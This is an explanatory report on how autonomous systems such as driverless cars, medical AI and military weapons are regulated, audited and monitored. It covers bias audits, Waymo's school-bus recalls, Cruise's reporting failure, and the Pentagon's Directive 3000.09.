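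Regulators are still working out how to check compliance. In September 2026, Britain listed requirements in the regulation that had no instructions for assessing them, and instructions that matched no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan has proposed examining whether systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task need their own provisions, because investigators may be unable to trace why such a model made a decision. A guidance document that could settle some questions of interpretation may be adopted in March 2027.

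### Results for different road users

The UN rules distinguish hazards by type of road user. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an annex lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals that the system may encounter. But the main duties, as Sidley and UN News describe them, do not include reporting miss rates or injuries separately for children, wheelchair users or people with different skin tones.

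The closest provision concerns who takes part in tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance that the European Commission proposed in April 2026 on what makes test participants representative. Under the proposal, makers should not test only with engineers as users, and should include a broad enough range of the behaviour and characteristics of other road users. The proposal also encourages makers to justify the number of participants statistically. Another proposal, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would name children and animals as examples of objects that matter for safety, since neither can be expected to follow traffic rules.

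A representative sample is not enough to reveal a disparity, because 1,000 pedestrians may include only about 100 children, too few to reliably tell a miss rate of 15% from one of 10%. An authority that wants to know whether a car protects children as well as adults has to ask for a sample with enough children and for separate results for each group. It could justify the request under the general duty to show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, but a maker could reply that the rules do not specify how large a disparity is allowed.

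### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Inside Global Tech notes that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems is in force. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify a driverless car without showing anyone that its software stops for pedestrians.

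Two robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals have followed different legal routes. Amazon's Zoox first declared that its vehicle met the federal standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that declaration, then closed the inquiry in August 2025 and exempted Zoox from some of the standards so the company could demonstrate the vehicles on public roads. Tesla instead certified its two-seat Cybercab itself, and the vehicle has been under investigation since September 2026.

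The regulator must decide whether to grant an exemption before the vehicle enters service, and can attach conditions. Under self-certification, it has to find a reason to intervene. The regulator does not approve the driving software under either route. Zoox's exemption concerns standards written for vehicles with human drivers, and a finding that the Cybercab meets those standards would not show that it drives safely.

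The SELF DRIVE Act would fill part of this gap by requiring makers to prepare a safety case. Representative Bob Latta introduced the bill in February 2026, and it has not become law. Critics object that makers would not have to submit the case routinely, so NHTSA might read it for the first time after a crash. Consumer Reports raised the same concern about any American use of the UN template, warning that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

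A safety case that stays in the company's files still has some value because it records what the maker knew and assumed before a crash. Such a record would have helped investigators in Tempe. NHTSA would need many more specialists to examine every case and every major software update, but a regulator could review the cases for new driverless services and sample the rest, so every maker would know that its case might be read.

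The bill could also remove the state approval that some driverless cars now need. California requires a permit before a company may deploy them, and Texas requires authorisation for commercial services. Sidley says the bill aims to replace these state rules with a clearer federal framework. If that framework did not require anyone to review the safety case in advance, some cars could be released with less scrutiny than they face now.

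NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance on topics including safety cases and remote assistance, and plans to accept public comments until July 2027. NHTSA explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that countries belonging to the agreement behind the UN template are expected to start a national process for incorporating some or all of the template. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why, but does not have to change its law.

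### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, but they have not finished deciding what evidence to accept for components built with machine learning. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI for public comment. The proposals mainly cover systems that assist or work with people, leaving more autonomous systems for later. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asked applicants to justify their training data and learning process, and included unfair bias in an ethics assessment. ED-324, the planned engineering guidance for machine learning, is still a draft. After publication, regulators will need to accept it as a way for developers to comply with the rules.

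In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence for a new autonomous diagnostic system before it reaches patients. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that developers report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. The guidance is not binding and does not set a maximum disparity between groups. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined public summaries of 692 AI devices that the agency had authorised and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies. Developers may have given the agency more information, but a hospital choosing a device can't see it.

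### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU AI Act has the broadest legal requirements on bias. Providers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or safety or lead to discrimination, and take measures to prevent and reduce them. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must describe how well the system performs for the groups of people on whom it will be used.

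The Act does not specify which definition of fairness applies or how much disparity is permitted. If a provider examines its data and finds that its system misses 10% of ill men and 15% of ill women, it still has to decide whether that difference is acceptable. Technical standards may eventually supply more detail. For many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so this part of the Act resembles self-certification.

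Driverless cars and aircraft are mostly outside these requirements. The Act leaves them to the EU's existing vehicle and aviation laws, but requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The AI Act therefore does not automatically fill the gap left by the UN driving rules, which do not include group results.

In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Until then, there will be no evidence of how well authorities enforce them.

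### A mandatory bias audit in practice

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 50 of 250 men (20%) and 30 of 200 women (15%), women's impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

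A ratio of 0.75 would fail the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 has no pass mark. The employer can publish the figure and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit does not measure whether the software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, because selection rates are calculated from all applicants, qualified or not.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%). The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is violating the law, uses no such software,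 or has concluded that its software is exempt.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They found that the city had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their software exempt. Auditors also had great difficulty getting the data they needed from employers and software vendors.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city was enforcing the law poorly. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such software to the city's helpline did not reach the department.

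Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of bias, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software made the decision, let alone how it treated everyone else. Similarly, a pedestrian whom a car nearly failed to detect rarely knows that it happened, let alone how well the car detects other people. A bias audit law for vehicles would therefore need a regulator that looks for violations itself and decides which systems the law covers. For an audit to keep a dangerous car off the road, the law would also need to set a maximum disparity between groups or a maximum miss rate for every group.

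### What makes an assessor independent

New York's rules bar auditors who helped develop or use the software, or who have a financial interest in the company that did. But the company can still choose and pay the auditor, so even an auditor with no other connection to it may lose the next contract for reporting unwelcome results.

An experiment with environmental auditors shows how much these incentives can matter. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at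 once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. But a regulator could copy the whole arrangement by charging manufacturers a fee and assigning the assessors itself.

Employees of the maker may know the system best, but they face even stronger pressure. The FAA allows some Boeing employees to perform checks on its behalf. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. Outside assessors know less about the system, so they need the raw test data, the software version and the right to run their own tests.

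Approval authorities also need to understand what they find. An authority may have excellent brake engineers but nobody who can judge whether a set of training images is representative. It can hire a specialist firm, but then it has to check whether that firm also works for the manufacturer. Sharing specialists between countries would reduce the cost, particularly since countries in the UN system are already expected to rely on each other's approvals.

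An assessor who cannot publish has little influence if the client ignores the findings. In New York, the employer publishes the audit summary, so the auditor's work can stay private if the employer fails to publish it. The NTSB cannot order a company to change a car, but it publishes its investigations, so anyone can read how Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman in Tempe. An assessor of driverless cars could have a similar right to publish its methods, main findings and unresolved doubts, while keeping source code and personal data confidential.

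## Monitoring after release and proving that a fix works

An assessor approves one version of a system on the evidence available at the time. After release, the developer changes the software, traffic changes, and situations occur that no test covered. Developers therefore have to keep collecting evidence while the system is in use, and need separate evidence that each repair works.

### What to watch

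Deaths and serious injuries are too rare to serve as a warning, so developers also watch for more common events that tend to precede them.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | The car hits a cyclist | A new fault may take months to cause one |
| Near misses | The car brakes hard just short of a pedestrian | The car's records may omit people it never detected |
| Rule violations | The car passes a stopped school bus | Somebody has to notice them |
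| Drift in inputs | The fleet begins to drive more at night | Drift shows that conditions changed, but not that the system handles them badly |
| Disparities | The car detects children later than adults | Few systems record who belongs to which group |

One common measure of drift is the population stability index. If a is a condition's share of the test data and b is its share in use, the index is

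sum over all conditions of (b − a) × ln(b / a)

Suppose 10% of the test images were taken at night, but the fleet now does 25% of its driving at night. The population stability index is 0.15 × ln 2.5 + (−0.15) × ln(0.75 / 0.9), or about 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is worth investigating. If the detector misses 5% of people by day and 20% by night, its overall miss rate has risen from 6.5% to 8.75%, even though the software hasn't changed.

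The harm an incident causes is a poor guide to how badly the system behaved. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, by its own model, an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools, because a careful driver might have approached more slowly. Waymo's cars have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which hurt nobody but broke a rule that every competent driver knows.

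### Changing the software without starting again

A developer that updates its software every few weeks cannot repeat every test for each update. Engineers work out which claims in the safety case depend on the part they changed, and collect new evidence for those claims. They also run regression tests, which check that the system can still do what it could do before. They then release the update to a few vehicles and keep the old version so they can restore it if needed.

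American medical device law has a formal version of this process. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In guidance completed in December 2024, the agency recommended that a plan for AI software describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the results meet the plan's criteria.

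For the retina system described earlier, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new camera. The protocol could require the new version to detect at least 85% of cases overall and a minimum share in each group of patients. Using the system to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

The protocol also has to limit how often developers reuse the same test patients. A version that really detects 82% of cases will still score 85% or more on 200 ill patients about one time in seven. A developer who tries ten such versions on fresh samples has about an 80% chance of getting at least one pass. Reusing one sample makes the problem harder to see, because developers gradually fit the system to those patients.

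### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children on an undivided two-lane road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway and its lights and stop sign were not visible to the car, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

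The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin school district to review video from its bus cameras. Its drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. The district's lawyers wrote in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of these came after Waymo gave an assurance on 5 November that it had updated its software. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours.

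Four days later Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). On 5 December Waymo announced a recall but said it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December and explained it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already contained features to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make the car drive on. Engineers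 noticed an increase in violations in October and identified the cause. They installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November.

In this way, a change to one part of a system can undermine a claim about another. An engineer who checked only whether the new predictions were more accurate could have approved the release. A regression test with stopped school buses might have revealed the problem.

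Waymo's explanation probably doesn't cover every violation. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations in Austin alone. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas the recall describes cars that yielded and then set off again. Blad also reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations since May 2025, which was three months before the August release.

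The five violations after 5 November do not prove that the fix failed, because the last was on 14 November and some cars did not receive the new software until the 17th. Violations after the 17th are stronger evidence that it failed. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Further violations on 19 December, 12 January and 14 January brought Austin's count to 23.

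The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the violation on 12 January, which had a different cause from the one in the recall. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Fixing the car's software alone could not have prevented the Waymo's violation, because the remote assistant made the error.

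In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported finishing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, adds that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

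"Most came after the fix" shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it does not show that the fix had no effect, since the period after the fix was also longer. In Austin, four violations occurred in roughly seven weeks of school after 17 November, compared with about ten expected at the earlier rate. The fix, or something else that changed at the same time, probably made violations less frequent.

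### Why the crash record did not reveal it

When CBS News asked about the investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall record, including twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). That record is compatible with a dangerous fault around school buses, partly because Waymo had driven most of its miles before the August release introduced the fault. Injuries can also be too rare to reveal such a fault quickly. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, Austin's 23 violations would have had about a 2% chance of injuring anyone, and a developer who waited for an injury would see an average of 1,000 violations first.

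A better measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo's safety chief said in January that the cars handle thousands of such encounters a week and do so better than human drivers. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered. Without that figure, outsiders cannot check the comparison.

Koopman tried to make the comparison using public data. Austin had recorded 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 for every 100 cars, and he estimates that about 1% of the city's human drivers had been caught. But NHTSA's figures imply that each Waymo drives about 1,000 miles a week, four or five times as much as a typical private car. Adjusting for distance reduces Waymo's rate from twelve times the human rate to between two and three times. The number of buses encountered per mile may also differ.

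He also argues that people learn from their tickets, because about 98% of ticketed drivers in Austin did not get a second ticket that term. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if only 1% of drivers get a ticket in a term, nearly all of those ticketed would avoid a second one even if they learned nothing.

### A test and a stopping rule for the fix

To test the fix before release, engineers could have replayed every recorded encounter with a stopped school bus, including the Austin violations, and required the new software to wait each time. They could then have varied the approach angle, the light and the position of other vehicles, and repeated the hardest cases on a track with a real bus. Because a remote assistant's mistake can also send the car past a bus, the test had to include the assistants too, for instance by showing them recorded scenes with known answers.

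Before releasing a fix, a developer needs to set the limit against which evidence from the road will be judged. Suppose Waymo had claimed that its fix would cut Austin's violations by at least 90%, from 1.5 to 0.15 a week, and had agreed to stop driving near school buses after a second violation within four school weeks. This rule would wrongly stop the cars about 12% of the time if the fix worked as claimed, and would stop them 98% of the time if it did nothing. The violations of 1 and 19 December both fell within the first four weeks, not counting the Thanksgiving holiday, so Waymo would have stopped driving near school buses before the January violations.

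Resuming would require more evidence than stopping. By the rule of three, the company would need 20 weeks of school without a violation to show that the rate was below 0.15 a week. The period covered by Waymo's reply, March to early November, contains roughly that many. If cameras had recorded every violation and police had issued a citation for each, the absence of citations would support a 90% reduction in Austin, but it can't establish one in places where buses have no cameras.

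Koopman proposed removing stopped school buses from the operational design domain until Waymo could show it had solved the problem. The company could have stopped operating during bus hours, as the district asked, or kept its cars away from scheduled stops at the published times. Passengers would have lost some service, but children would not have been exposed to each new attempted fix.

### Narrowing the operating conditions

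Waymo narrowed its operating conditions after two later failures. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove in. That day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 vehicles and describes this restriction as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development.

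In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to recognise and avoid the zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the failure recurred, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November, it still had no final remedy.

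A restriction works quickly because the car does not need a new skill, but it protects people only if the car can recognise the boundary. A map can reliably keep a car off freeways, but a restriction on flooded roads also depends on forecasts, which can miss a blocked drain. To lift the restriction, the developer needs a test at least as demanding as the one for a new release. Eleven incidents in six weeks are strong evidence that the cars were not ready for freeways.

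### What happens when the operator leaves something out

Regulators usually depend on the operator for data, and Cruise's October 2023 crash in San Francisco shows how that can go wrong. The driverless taxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. The dragging mattered most to regulators because the taxi's software caused it and could do so again.

Cruise staff met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, while Cruise said it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video but that internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it aloud. Cruise also left it out of its early written reports to NHTSA.

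The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

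Cruise chose what to describe about the crash, so a rule requiring the operator to describe it would not have been enough. A regulator can reduce the risk of selective reporting by requiring the complete sensor recording, from well before the first impact until someone has secured the vehicle. The UN rules on reports from vehicles in service will have the same problem if authorities receive only the maker's summary.

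### Monitoring disparities when nobody records the groups

A car's detection log does not record the ages of the people it passes, and it omits anyone the car failed to detect. Engineers can still find many late detections. If the car tracks a pedestrian at 20 metres, software can follow that person back through the recording to the first image in which they are visible, then compare their distance in that image with their distance when the detector first reported them. To find people the detector never reported, reviewers have to examine a random sample of recordings or use another sensor, such as lidar.

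The engineers can then sort people by something the sensors measure. Height separates most young children from adults, though it would also put some wheelchair users in the children's group. Trained reviewers can label a sample more carefully and delete the images afterwards to protect privacy.

Mistakes in sorting usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a detector misses 2% of adults and 5% of children. If 80% of the people labelled as children really are children, and 98% of those labelled as adults are adults, the measured miss rates are 4.4% and 2.06%. The apparent gap is 2.34 points, although the true gap is 3. If engineers know how accurate the labels are, they can correct the result:

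true gap = measured gap / (share of "children" who are children + share of "adults" who are adults − 1)

Here, 2.34 / (0.8 + 0.98 − 1) gives 3 points. The correction assumes that mislabelled people are as hard to detect as others in their true group. But children whom the software mistakes for adults are probably tall, which makes them easier to detect than most children, so the corrected figure may still be wrong.

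Hospitals can ask patients to state their ethnicity voluntarily and give the answers to an independent auditor, but patients who decline may differ from those who answer.

Another approach is to monitor situations that mainly affect one group. Developers can count how often cars pass stopped school buses without recording anyone's age, because most of the people at risk are children. They could also track how cars behave near care homes or outside schools for blind pupils. One of the Austin violations, on 14 January, involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. A separate count for those routes could show whether these children face more risk than others.

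## Comparing published ethical principles with engineering results

Crash reports and detection logs record what a system did in service. Published ethical principles state what its makers or users promised. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them promising safety, fairness and human control. An outsider can compare a promise with the engineering behind it by asking six questions:

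1. What property of the system does the principle imply?
2. How would someone measure that property?
3. What result would be good enough?
4. What evidence exists?
5. Who has checked the evidence, and were they free to report a bad result?
6. What happens if the system falls short?

Suppose a company promises that its delivery drones will treat every community fairly. The drones arrive equally quickly in two districts, but they crash twice per 100,000 flights over one and six times over the other. The company has kept its promise if "fairly" means equal delivery times, but not if it means equal crash risk. Unless the company defined the term in advance, it can choose whichever meaning suits the results.

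Some principles commit a company to an effort rather than a result. A company that promises to "work to reduce" crashes can keep that promise even if the crash rate does not fall, for example by holding a training day. An outsider therefore has to ask separately whether the company took steps to reduce crashes and whether those steps worked.

### Mittelstadt's argument

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, who later co-wrote the paper on levelling down, compares AI development with medicine. His argument has four steps:

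1. Published AI principles closely resemble the traditional principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and acting justly.
2. Those principles influence doctors because medicine supports them in four ways. Doctors share an aim and a duty to put the patient first, they inherit detailed professional norms, they have tested methods for turning principles into decisions, and courts and licensing bodies can punish them.
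3. AI development largely lacks these supports.
4. Principles alone will therefore probably not do for AI what they have done for medicine.

The third step applies more to some autonomous systems than to others. Aircraft engineers have detailed standards, and a regulator can ground their aircraft. Armed forces have long professional traditions, military courts and a written body of law on war. But soldiers owe their first loyalty to one side in a war, unlike doctors, whose duty is to the patient. Civilians near a target cannot choose the weapon's maker or refuse its use. Armed forces therefore have some of the supports Mittelstadt describes, but no duty to put the people most at risk first.

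A common reply is that principles are a necessary first step, because someone has to decide that a property matters before anyone can measure it. This is compatible with Mittelstadt's conclusion, which is only that principles are not enough by themselves. In *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, Elizabeth Seger (2022) accepts that principles often fail as a starting point for design rules, but defends them mainly for their influence on culture, since people who repeatedly hear the same aims may come to treat them as part of the job.

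### What principles change in practice

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, some of whom also saw the ethics code of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals. Seeing the code made no significant difference to their answers. The experiment did not test Seger's claim, because participants spent a few minutes with the code, not years in an organisation that takes it seriously.

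Specific promises are easier to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on what they had disclosed about eight commitments made in 2023. The average score was about half the maximum. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good security that it does not describe publicly, so the scores measure disclosure better than practice. However, undisclosed evidence is of little use to outsiders judging whether a company has kept its promise.

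Publishing measurements seems to have had a larger effect. In 2018 an audit called *Gender Shades* reported how often three companies' face-analysis programs misjudged people's gender. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the programs for *Actionable Auditing* and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Programs from two companies that the first audit had not covered misjudged the gender of 31% and 23% of these women. Their earlier error rates are unknown, so the comparison does not prove that the audit caused the improvement. But the audit named the companies and published an error rate for a specific group. This answered the questions about property, metric and evidence, although the audit set no threshold.

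### The Pentagon's principles and its weapons directive

The gap between principles and public evidence is widest for autonomous weapons. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI, which require its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "equitable" principle commits the department to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities", but it does not specify which groups to compare or how large a disparity may remain.

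The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies the five principles to weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The main requirements are these:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
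- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes.
- If the weapon cannot keep to the intended time and area, it must stop the attack or ask an operator for further input.
- Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service.
- Lawyers must review whether the weapon is consistent with the law of war.

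Some weapons do not need the senior approvals, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the legal review that the directive separately requires.

The directive answers some of the six questions better than the principles do. It assigns people to check each weapon and allows them to reject it. It also orders officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles and to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. But it sets no such thresholds itself, and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, without giving a number for "acceptable". In November 2023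 the Pentagon's AI office released a voluntary toolkit to help project teams follow the principles.

Human judgment is equally hard to measure. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision, like the 2012 original, does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate. Even officials describe the rule inconsistently. In 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop". But a weapon that meets the directive's definition of autonomous can attack without anyone approving the target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected a US colonel who made a similar claim in 2021. A commander who chooses where and when to release the weapon exercises judgment without approving each attack, and this may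 satisfy the directive.

Outsiders can learn little from the record of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Before the 2023 revision, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. Advocates of the revised directive told Breaking Defense that its flowchart and new working group would help weapons programmes through the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Neither side can show how strict the process is without a list of approved and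 rejected weapons.

### Changes since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. The office oversees realistic testing of major weapons and, under the directive, judges whether autonomous ones have met the standard. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save over $300 million a year. The cuts leave fewer independent people to check weapons testing, but they do not prove that testing has become worse, because the armed services still run their own tests.

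In January 2026 the Pentagon published a six-page strategy for adopting AI faster. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy does not mention the ethical principles. It bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" and requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". The principles still apply to weapons because the 2023 directive includes them in full, but the contract rule removes a possible outside check by AI companies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

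President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered an annual review of the directive.

The government justifies the change by arguing that earlier administrations imposed bureaucracy that delayed useful technology, while rivals fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can make attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for their use. It orders standard test methods within 120 days and plans for a test range.

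These answer the first question, and the test methods could answer the second. A yearly review also makes sense for technology that changes so quickly. But the memorandum sets no thresholds, and the only bias it mentions is "ideological bias". That term doesn't cover a targeting system's errors, such as mistaking hunters for fighters or failing to detect people in wheelchairs. Officials could therefore satisfy the memorandum's wording on bias without measuring the errors that the 2020 principle was meant to reduce.

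Critics have concentrated on the speed of the revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent American troops' own weapons from attacking them. He warned that allies might withdraw access to bases after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC considers the memorandum's references to civil liberties lip service.

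Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. The military has a strong incentive to prevent errors that waste a weapon or kill its own troops, but a weaker one to prevent errors that harm foreign civilians, since those may not affect whether the mission succeeds.

The deadline for the new directive was 3 September 2026. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. Definitions were among the unsettled questions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The definition matters because software that only recommends targets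 to people can fall outside the directive's senior review.

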